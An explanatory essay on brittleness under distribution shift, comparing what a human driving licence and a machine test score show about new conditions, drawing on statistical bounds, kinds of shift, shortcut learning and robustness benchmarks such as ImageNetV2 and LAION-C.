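# Brittleness under distribution shift: does a human's record say more about new conditions than a machine's test score?

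## Why a licence is said to show more than a test score

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence, is a sharp loss of performance after a change in conditions that a competent person would handle easily. The usual cause is a distribution shift, in which the mix of cases a system meets in use differs from the mix on which its developers trained and tested it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, calls the result "out-of-distribution failure", meaning that a system does not do its job on inputs, environments or tasks absent from its training.

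People also work in conditions they were never tested in. We license drivers after a short test, for example, and then let them drive unsupervised. Whether a machine with the same score should get the same freedom depends on what the score is evidence of. One common answer is that a person's score is better evidence about new conditions, because we already know a great deal about how people work and how they go wrong.

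### The puzzle about the road test

Most licensing tests check eyesight, knowledge of the traffic rules and the physical skills of handling a car, according to Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) reports their list and their proposal that self-driving cars should have to pass a licensing test too. The tests rarely cover bad weather. British examiners do not carry out tests on icy roads or in flooding, thick fog or high winds, according to the government's page *If your test is cancelled or there's bad weather*. Yet the same licence allows a teenager who passes on a mild afternoon to drive in fog that evening, on ice in January and in unfamiliar cities.

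On 1 May 2012 a machine passed a test of roughly this kind, when two officials from Nevada's motor vehicle department rode around Las Vegas in Google's self-driving Toyota Prius. Harris later obtained the driving log and e-mails and reported on them in *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. Google had chosen the route, and its engineers had to take control twice in 22 kilometres, once after the car stopped at a partly blocked road. The company had also told the state that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog. The head of the department wrote to colleagues that they could not fail an applicant on traffic circles if the applicant said the vehicle could not yet handle them. An examiner would be unlikely to make that allowance for a teenager. Nevada then gave the car a licence for testing, which is much more limited than the licence a teenager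 gets.

According to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), the company's driverless taxis may now run in California on freeways, on roads with any speed limit, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. They may not run driverless when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo calls its technology highly transferable to new places, but it completes a validation process before starting driverless service in any new area, whereas a person who moves from Leeds to Glasgow can drive there without any such check.

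The question is what anyone can reasonably infer from a pass, whoever requires the test. The law does not necessarily set machines a harder test than people. An opinion piece in The Hill complains that first-time drivers in the United States must pass a basic test while self-driving vehicles need not.

### What a test score is

A model here is a computer program that takes an input, such as a camera image, and produces an output, such as a prediction or a steering command. Developers train most modern models rather than writing them rule by rule. The training procedure runs through a large set of examples, called the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those examples. To check whether the model has learned anything that applies beyond those examples, developers try it on a test set, which contains examples with known answers that they kept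 out of the training.

A benchmark is a shared, public version of this arrangement. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break it into four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric for scoring, and a leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, in which a model must identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87 percent right.

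The score of 99.87 percent is a good estimate of accuracy on further images from the same source if the test images are a fair and large enough sample and nobody used them in training. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M yields an inference I only together with assumptions A. To infer from the score that the model can read digits off a muddy number plate, we would need to assume, for instance, that mud leaves intact whatever features the model relies on.

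They take this scheme from psychological testing, where an employer who hires on the basis of an intelligence test relies on the same sort of assumptions. Human tests need such assumptions too, so if a licence is good evidence about driving on ice, some A must hold for the driver that nobody has established for the car.

### "Being 16"

In 2016 Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, suggested what the missing assumption might be. He had often heard the argument that a road test good enough for a 16-year-old should be good enough for a car. He replied that passing the test is only half of what a licence requires, and the other half is being 16. A twelve-year-old who handles a car superbly and knows every rule still can't get a licence, so society must require maturity as well as skill. By maturity Koopman meant the ability to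 notice that something is wrong, get the car to a safe state, improvise, and make allowances for other drivers who are having a bad day. He granted that age is an imperfect proxy for this, since the youngest and oldest drivers have more mishaps, but thought the arrangement worked well enough for society to leave it mostly alone.

*Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) goes through the driving exam part by part. The written part covers the rules but not when to break them, for example by crossing a double yellow line to get round a broken-down truck. The road part covers parallel parking and turn signals but not spin-outs, burst tyres or failed brakes. Showing a birth certificate is also part of the exam, though people do not think of it as a test. It proves that the candidate is a 16-year-old human, and from this the licensing office infers, without checking,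 that the candidate can cope with ambiguity and will slow down when a situation stops making sense.

Koopman supports this with two empirical claims, that people do remarkably well when something completely unexpected happens and that machine learning is notoriously bad at detecting when it is in unfamiliar conditions. Both are plausible, but Koopman gives little data for either, and the second describes the technology of 2020. The birth certificate example shows only that the licensing system relies on an assumption about people that it never tests.

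De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) also put it this way in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*. They write that people "are presumed (rightly or wrongly)" to have the common sense to behave ethically in driving situations beyond the standard test. Automated vehicles are not presumed to have it and, in their view, probably should not be. As "rightly or wrongly" allows, the presumption about people could be universal and still false. If it is false, the remedy might be to trust people less in new conditions, without changing how far we trust machines.

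Ivan Gavran's blog post *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* applies the same reasoning to software. A few tests are often enough to convince us that a program written by a person works, because we know what mistakes programmers typically make and can judge whether the tests would expose them. For a program written by an AI agent, Gavran would want far more tests or, better, a formal model of the program to generate them. He also points out that we stop trusting people when drink or failing eyesight makes them unpredictable. This suggests that we trust people for their predictability, and that being human matters mainly as a sign of it.

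### The argument in four premises

Put together, these replies amount to an argument with four premises.

1. A test samples some conditions, so trust in other conditions needs a further reason.
2. For people, our knowledge of other people supplies that reason.
3. For machines it does not, because their errors need not follow human patterns.
4. We built our safeguards for human errors.

The conclusion is that equal scores do not warrant equal trust in new conditions.

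The first three premises are about evidence and would support the conclusion without the fourth. Premise 4 is about consequences. Under this premise, the people and procedures meant to catch errors are more likely to miss an unfamiliar kind, which is a reason for caution even where errors are rare.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) come closest to a formal version of this argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They ask why we can infer from a short exam that a student has understood a concept, such as the haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function that labels every string of text that could bear on haikus as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *c*, is correct. *H* is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. It is small because people misunderstand in orderly ways. Someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables, for instance,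 will get every example wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a few questions, which the paper calls a keystone set, such that anyone whose interpretation is in *H* and who answers them all correctly must hold *c*. *L* is the set of interpretations that language models might hold. The same questions are a valid test for models if *L* = *H*. If *L* contains other misreadings, a model can answer the whole keystone set correctly and still have the concept wrong.

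This shows that the human exam reaches beyond its own questions because *H* is small. It also shows that the condition *L* = *H* is stronger than necessary. The exam works for models as long as the keystone questions rule out every wrong interpretation in *L*, which they could do even if machines misunderstood things in ways no human would. An examiner who knew those ways could write questions to catch them. So our ignorance of machine errors matters more to premise 3 than their strangeness does.

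Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for such cases in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still gave wrong answers to roughly 28 percent of yes-or-no questions about whether an example fitted it, compared with the 50 percent error rate expected from guessing. They also failed about 40 percent of tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, so these rates describe only older models, but they show that there was once a large gap between passing a test on a concept and understanding it.

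Another version of premise 2 is more about how people learn than about errors. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argues that because no one is born knowing chess, a person who plays it well must have acquired the skill through a general ability to learn, which will also help with other tasks. He argues that this inference fails for a system that reached the same strength in another way, since unlimited training data can produce skill at one task without any such ability. Sivak and Schoettle drew a similar distinction for driving. According to Fortune (2015), they held that practice in good conditions improves a teenager's driving in rough ones but does nothing for a driverless car, which needs a software update. The magazine added that machine learning could change that.

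The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give an everyday version of premises 2 to 4 in their essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). They write that people err at the edges of what they know, and that these mistakes cluster, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an "I don't know". This is why casinos rotate their dealers, and why hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Language models' mistakes, on this account, are scattered across subjects and stated with full confidence. Schneier and Sanders support this with examples but no measurements, and they concede some similarities between models and people. Small changes of wording can change a model's answers, but they also change people's answers to opinion polls, and con artists use some of the same tricks on people that get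 models to break their rules.

### Failing differently and failing more

This argument is consistent with machines being much better than humans on average, at driving or any other task. In *Autonomous cars need common sense*, Igal Raichelgauz, who has a commercial interest because he runs a driving-software company, repeats Waymo's figure of 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles. He also says that such cars fail in ways no human would. Both can be true because an average weights each condition by how often it came up. If flooded roads made up one mile in 100,000, then 220 million miles would include about 2,200 flooded ones, and a very poor record on those would barely change the total. A passenger could therefore sensibly prefer the machine for the daily commute without knowing what it would do in a flood.

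### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 is close to a truism, and evidence could at most make it matter less. If a test covered nearly everything a driver will meet, little would be left to infer. *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (Virginia Tech, 2026) describes work toward such a test. The researchers drew about 300,000 segments of ordinary human driving from a large database and selected a small number of cases to represent the whole range, including dangerous moments. But Henry Liu, who wants a driver's test for self-driving cars, acknowledged in a report carried by Fortune (2024) that no test could prevent all crashes.

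Premise 2 is easier to challenge than its familiarity suggests. It would be weakened if passing the road test predicted little about later driving, or if people in unfamiliar conditions failed abruptly and in ways that surprised other people. Chollet's version would be weakened if human skills were so narrow that competence on dry roads did not carry over to ice.

Two findings would weaken premise 3. Machines might fail on the same cases as people more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Or their errors might remain unlike people's but become understood well enough that experienced users could say in advance where a given system will fail. Matching scores settle neither question, because similar performance does not imply similar mechanisms, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists who give their tests to language models. Odd errors do not settle them either,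 because a bizarre mistake on one item is weak evidence about the next thousand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an "anthropocentric bias", the habit of dismissing a capacity because a machine does not reach it in a recognisably human way, or of holding models to standards that people would not meet.

Premise 4 would fail if existing checks caught machine errors about as often as human ones. It would also be weaker if machines allowed better checks than people do. Schneier and Sanders mention one such check, which is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. A human colleague would not tolerate being questioned this way.

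## What a test result guarantees and where the guarantee ends

Premise 1, that a test samples only some conditions, has an exact counterpart in statistics. A test score supports a guarantee about further cases from the same source as the test cases, and we can calculate how strong that guarantee is. The same calculation gives no number for cases from other sources.

### More cases from the same source

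Suppose a developer tries a finished model on *n* test cases. The measured error is the fraction it gets wrong. The true error is the fraction it would get wrong over an endless supply of cases from the same source. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 · exp(−2*nt*²)

The left side is the probability that the test is off by *t* or more. If we set the right side to 5 percent and *n* to 10,000, *t* is about 0.0136, so with 95 percent confidence the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error. A model that got 2 percent of those cases wrong would have a true error between 0.6 and 3.4 percent. With 1,000 cases the margin is 4.3 points and with 100 it is 13.6, since halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

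The inequality holds for any model and any source of cases, which makes it rather cautious. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a textbook chapter, compares it with the usual approximation by a bell curve. To get within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, the approximation requires about 10,000 cases and Hoeffding's inequality about 15,000. (The 15,000 protects against an error in one direction only. Protecting against both takes about 18,400.)

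The conditions on the MNIST score apply here too. Freiesleben and Zezulka state them more strictly, requiring that the test be independent of the model and that its cases be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of input and right answer.

Developers can easily break the condition that the test be independent of the model. Once they change the model in response to a score, the next score on the same cases no longer comes from a fresh test. Dive into Deep Learning points out that even without such tuning, a developer who tries 20 models on one test set may have no assurance that all 20 scores are sound, because each has a 5 percent chance of being misleading.

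The guarantee holds only for one fixed distribution. The "true error" in the inequality is the error on cases from the same source as the test cases. If the source changes, we need the error on the new source, which the formula doesn't cover. A bigger test from the old source doesn't help. A million cases from dry roads would let us estimate the dry-road error to within 0.14 percentage points, but we would be just as uncertain about the error on ice.

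Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example. A model sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and then the two words swap meanings. The pictures haven't changed, but a model that had 1 percent error now has 99 percent error. A test result therefore puts no limit on the error in new conditions unless we assume something about how they relate to the old ones. The chapter also notes that models sometimes work despite a shift, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the model will fail.

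### Three kinds of shift

Write *x* for the input and *y* for the right answer. Let *p* stand for probabilities in the test data and *q* for probabilities in the new setting. The probability of meeting a given input together with a given answer splits up in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x*|*y*)

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of the answer given the input, and *p*(*x*|*y*) is the probability of the input given the answer. Researchers classify shifts by which of these probabilities changes, although their names for the classes vary.

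In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not: *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), while *q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*). Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. The definition of a roadside had not changed, but the game drew every roadside with the same simple texture, and real roadsides looked different. The chapter doesn't name the company, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

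In label shift, the answers become more or less common, but each answer goes with the same sort of input as before: *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), while *q*(*x*|*y*) = *p*(*x*|*y*). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease, and finds in January that the detector flags 5 percent of them. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but the chance that a patient with a given symptom has it can change a great deal. Say 90 percent of pneumonia patients cough and 10 percent of other patients do. When 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, a patient who coughs has about a 0.9 percent chance of having it. When 5 percent of patients have it, that chance is about 32 percent.

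Concept shift is a change in the right answer for a given input. In its strict form, *q*(*y*|*x*) ≠ *p*(*y*|*x*) while *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) gives an example. Before 2020, a radiologist might have labelled certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia. Afterwards, the right label for the same patches might be COVID-19. A model that had learned the old label perfectly would then be wrong on such images.

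Knowing which kind of shift has happened can be enough to restore a guarantee. Suppose the pneumonia detector flags 90 percent of patients with the disease and 2 percent of those without it, and in January it flags 6.4 percent of everyone. If the change is pure label shift, those first two rates still hold, and algebra gives the new rate of disease as 5 percent. The hospital can then work out the detector's January error rate, about 2.4 percent, without checking any diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues prove that this method's estimates approach the true values as the data grow, provided that the shift really is label shift, the training data included every answer, and the detector's outputs distinguish the answers.

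In practice it may be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* followed a model that warns staff of possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 percent in the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21 percent in the three weeks after. The alert counts fit two explanations. More patients may have had sepsis, which would be label shift, or patients with a new disease may have resembled sepsis patients without having it, in which case the 90-and-2 reasoning would go wrong.

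A shift can also come from a change in how records are kept. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2019 to predict deaths in one US hospital, and tested each model on every year. The years fell into two groups, before and after the hospital adopted a new edition of the standard disease codes, and the switch coincided with worse performance. This is a correlation across twelve yearly batches with slightly uncertain dates, but it suggests that a model can get worse when staff change how they record illness, even if the patients are much the same.

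### When a rare case becomes common

All three kinds of shift change the mix of cases the system meets. An edge case is a single situation that the designers or the training data covered thinly, and it can turn up even when the mix has not changed. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, a shift is a reason to retrain or withdraw the model, whereas an isolated odd input is usually a reason to distrust only the output for that input. Attackers, by contrast, choose inputs because the system gets them wrong, so an input's frequency in ordinary use does not indicate how often it will appear in an attack.

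Edge cases and shifts meet when something that was rare in testing becomes common in use. Take a system that errs on 1 percent of ordinary cases and 40 percent of a rare kind. If 1 percent of the test cases are of the rare kind, the test error is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 1.4%

At a site where 20 percent of cases are of that kind, the error is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 40% = 8.8%

Neither the system nor the right answer to any case has changed, so this is covariate shift. A second system that errs on 1.4 percent of cases of each kind would get the same test score, but its error would still be 1.4 percent at the new site. The overall test score is therefore not enough to tell which system's error will grow sixfold there.

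A developer who knew about the rare kind could do better by scoring it separately. A test of 10,000 cases would contain about 100 of them, and Hoeffding's margin for 100 cases is 13.6 points, so the 40 percent could really be anything from 26 to 54. The forecast for the new site would then be a vague but useful range of about 6 to 12 percent, leaving aside the uncertainty about ordinary cases. Forecasting this way, which statisticians call importance weighting, amounts to counting each rare test case 20 times, since such cases are 20 times as common at the new site, and each ordinary case a little less than once.

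Weighting fails if the test contains no cases of the rare kind, because there is nothing to weight. If one case in 10,000 is of that kind, a test of 10,000 cases has more than a one-in-three chance of including none. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) argue in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that training has the same limit, with no guarantee for kinds of variation missing from the training data. Weighting also requires the developer to know that the rare kind exists and matters, which is often the hard part.

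### A bound for new conditions

Can we say anything about a new setting in which we have plenty of inputs but no right answers? The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a predictor *h* that sorts inputs into two classes, it reads, leaving out a term for sampling error:

error of *h* in the new setting ≤ error of *h* in the old setting + ½*d* + λ

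The error in the old setting is what an ordinary test estimates.

The distance *d* measures how different the old and new inputs are for a given learning method. Any two predictors that the method could have produced will disagree at some rate in the old setting and at some rate in the new one. Half of *d* is the largest gap between those two rates across all such pairs. Disagreement doesn't depend on which predictor is right, so in principle *d* can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, that type of model can't tell the settings apart.

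λ is the combined error, old setting plus new, of the best shared predictor, meaning the one predictor for which that sum is smallest. A small λ means that there is some single way of doing the task that works in both places. If λ is large there isn't one, and learning from the old setting alone can't be expected to produce it.

The proof compares *h* with the best shared predictor, *h*\*. In the new setting, *h* can only be wrong where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the new setting is at most their rate in the old setting plus ½*d*. In the old setting, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the three terms of the bound.

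In the rare-case example, moving from 1 to 20 percent rare cases can change the disagreement between two predictors by at most 19 percentage points, so ½*d* is at most 0.19. If some available predictor gets every case right at both rates, λ is zero, and the bound is 1.4 + 19 = 20.4 percent. The actual error was 8.8 percent, so the bound is correct but loose.

Without labelled data from the new setting, nobody can check that λ is small. In the cats and dogs example, the words could either keep their meanings in the new setting or swap. The pictures don't change in either case, so *d* is zero in both. If the words keep their meanings, λ is near zero, provided a good classifier exists. If they swap, λ is 1, because any predictor that is right about a picture in the old setting is wrong about it in the new one. No calculation on the pictures alone can distinguish the two cases, so estimating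 λ requires knowing what people now call the animals.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled data from the new setting to estimate λ, the error of the best shared predictor, would have little need to adapt an old model. In their experiments, which sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, they assumed that λ was negligible. That seems reasonable because words of praise are mostly the same for books and kitchenware, but the assumption comes from knowledge of English, not from the bound. Their estimates were also too loose to use as error rates. For two types of product, the distance alone came out well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. Still, the estimates roughly followed the real errors, which were higher for more distant product types.

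Other theorems share this problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds much the same ingredients across the bounds it reviews, and notes that the last of them usually requires some labelled data from the new setting. Such labels are often scarce. Castro and colleagues observe that once a model is in use, clinical images arrive without confirmed diagnoses, which makes its performance difficult or impossible to assess. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) adds that testing directly for label shift also requires confirmed outcomes, though fewer than testing for concept shift. Methods that do not need these outcomes, such as the one Lipton and colleagues propose, rely on assumptions instead.

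### The same limits for a person

In these formulas, *h* can be anything that takes a case and gives an answer, whether a computer program, a learner driver or a medical student.

A driving test alone guarantees less about a learner than a test set does about a model. If an examiner scored 40 manoeuvres, Hoeffding's margin would be 21 percentage points even if they were independent, compared with 1.4 for a model with 10,000 test cases. They are not independent, since they all happen on one afternoon with one examiner in the same few streets. The guarantee also requires that whatever took the test stays fixed. A model can be frozen, but a learner may be nervous on the day, improve over the following year and drive home tired. Learners also prepare for the particular test, for instance by practising on the roads around the test centre. Machine learning has a similar problem. Hardt (2025), in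 *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' complaint that researchers fit their models too closely to benchmarks, which makes the scores misleading, especially in comparisons between humans and machines.

A person's test result, like a model's, puts no limit on the error in conditions the test did not sample. Someone who passes a driving test on dry roads may drive well or badly on ice. If one of the two systems that scored 1.4 percent were a person, the scores still would not show which of the two was about to get six times worse. Any reason to expect the person to do better must come from outside the test, for example from how other people who passed it later performed.

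## Why trained systems fail in new conditions

Systems with equal test scores can perform differently in new conditions because many rules give the right answers on one test, and the score does not show which rule a model has learned. Researchers have tested thousands of models, mostly for image recognition, in conditions unlike their training, so there is some evidence of how these models perform outside the original test.

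### Shortcuts

During training, a model can improve its fit to the examples by using any feature that helps predict the answer. If nearly all the cows in the training photos stand on grass, a model can find most cows by detecting grass. The test photos usually come from the same collection, so their cows mostly stand on grass too. A model that detects grass therefore scores about the same as one that detects cows, and the difference appears only in photos of cows in other places, such as on a beach.

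Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it works on the usual test but fails in other conditions. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have been enough to sort the pictures correctly. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned to sort by location. People would normally go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location.

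A held-out test can reveal memorising, but not a shortcut that also works on the test cases. Detecting the shortcut requires a test in which the accidental feature no longer goes with the answer, and the tester must suspect the feature to build one. Some shortcuts are much harder to suspect than grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that label a cat as an elephant if its outline is filled with elephant skin, and others that rely on fine patterns people can barely see. Some chest X-ray models have relied on marks that identify the hospital.

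People and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues retell a colleague's story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls but were actually smelling the paint. A student who memorises a chapter may score higher on a multiple-choice exam than one who tried to understand it. A pass can therefore mislead us about a person too, though teachers know that students memorise and can test for it.

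Larger models still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, after extra training on cases where an accidental feature points to the wrong answer. The more kinds of accidental feature the training included, the better the models did on kinds they had not seen. But they got worse on ordinary images, which suggests that shortcuts had contributed to their good scores.

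Checking that a correction has worked is also difficult. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for removing known shortcuts and found that the validation scores used to choose among corrected models were well above the models' final test scores. Most of its datasets had only two validation images for each rare combination, the equivalent of a cow on a beach, so a model could get both right by luck.

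### Same training, same score, different behaviour

Shortcuts do not come only from the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that two models trained in the same way on the same data often have different faults. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test score. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers the procedure starts from, then determine which model it returns.

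One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on a disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D*. A forecaster can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and *D* separately. β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5 percent with the second. With a few weeks of data, the forecaster could get either answer, depending on where the fitting procedure started.

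The same thing happens in image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photos. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers found no clear link between a copy's two scores, so picking the copy with the best ordinary test score would not have been a way to get a robust one.

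The spread grew about twentyfold but was still small next to the 56-point drop the copies shared. A tester who knew the accuracy of 49 copies on pixelated photos could usually have predicted the fiftieth's to within about five points. Copies from one training procedure are about as close a reference class as a machine can have, and here each copy's average accuracy was quite a good guide to the others'.

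The scores were less informative about particular images. On ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and places, the copies' accuracies were within a fraction of a point of each other, but two copies typically gave different answers to 51 percent of the photos, compared with 25 percent for ordinary photos of the same kinds of object. A larger network, first trained on 300 million images, did much better on pixelated photos, scoring 55.5 percent. Its copies also varied less on those photos, but they varied more than the smaller network's copies on low-contrast photos.

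### Accuracy before and after a shift

Much of the early evidence on distribution shift comes from new versions of the ImageNet test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using photos from the same website and period and giving labellers the same instructions. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, ImageNetV2. The ranking of models hardly changed, and the best ones lost slightly less than the others, which is evidence against the suspicion that a decade of tuning had fitted models to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest ones, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

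Other tests changed the conditions on purpose. ImageNet-C, also from 2019, adds artificial damage such as blur, pixelation or simulated snow to the standard test photos. *ObjectNet*, by Barbu and colleagues, used random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints and reported a 40–45 percent drop in performance. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argued that Barbu and colleagues had run the models on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the object alone, so some of that drop may be due to clutter.

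Although these drops are large, some of them are very regular. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that a model's new accuracy was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3 percent on the original test, this gives 66.7 percent. Its actual score was 67.0.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern elsewhere in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many models of different designs on one source of data, tested each on that source and on a changed one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. In many cases the points fell almost on a straight line when the axes were stretched near 0 and 100 percent. A straight line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in accuracy when models trained on ImageNet were tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4 percent when models trained on older satellite photos were tested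 on newer ones. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data from the same source moved it along the same line.

Suppose a regulator has labelled photos from snowy roads and has scored thirty older models on both ordinary and snowy photos. If plotting the two scores against each other gives a line, the regulator can estimate a new model's accuracy in snow from its ordinary score alone. Ben-David and colleagues' bound only sets an upper limit on the error, often a very loose one, whereas the line gives an estimate. But the estimate isn't guaranteed, and someone must first have tested similar models on snowy photos. We make the same sort of inference about drivers when we rely on the record of others who took the same test.

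Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical case in which the line appears. Picture two classes of input as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their width by γ, and nudges their centres in a random direction. For a model that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

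where Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95 percent accuracy falls to 87.5 percent, and one with 99 percent falls to 95 percent. The random nudge hardly matters because, in so many dimensions, it is unlikely to point in the direction the model relies on. An attacker who knows the model can choose exactly that direction, so the line need not hold under attack. It can also break if a model's earlier training contained information about the shift.

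Exceptions are common enough that a tester could not assume that models' accuracy before and after a shift would follow a line. For small photos with random noise added, the line explained only 44 percent of the variation. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent. On wildlife photos from new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where higher accuracy before the shift was associated with lower accuracy after it. In such cases, a developer who chose the model with the best ordinary score would miss the models that did best in the new conditions.

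The line is compatible with the results from the 50 copies of ResNet-50, because a line across models that score from 40 to 80 percent gives little information about copies whose ordinary scores differ by a tenth of a point.

### When models train on the web

Blurred photos were new to models trained only on ImageNet. Many newer models train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blurred photos are common. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling the damaged ones in ImageNet-C. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model can handle new kinds of damage, or only that it has seen this kind before.

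Li and colleagues designed six new distortions that they thought very unlikely to occur on the web. Each has five strengths. The weakest leaves images fairly easy to recognise, and the strongest reduces either people or a typical recent model to guessing. They applied the distortions to photos from 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, to make more than 130,000 images. The new images were about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

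They tested 58 vision models, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 students in a darkened room. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and could earn a bonus for doing well. The warm-up used other distortions so that the students could not practise on the ones being tested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five distortion strengths.

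| Distortion | What happens to the photo | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small photos of matching colour replace its tiles | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Strips and colours slide sideways | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent vertical strokes replace the picture | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
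| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover it | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Patches of other photos cover it | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

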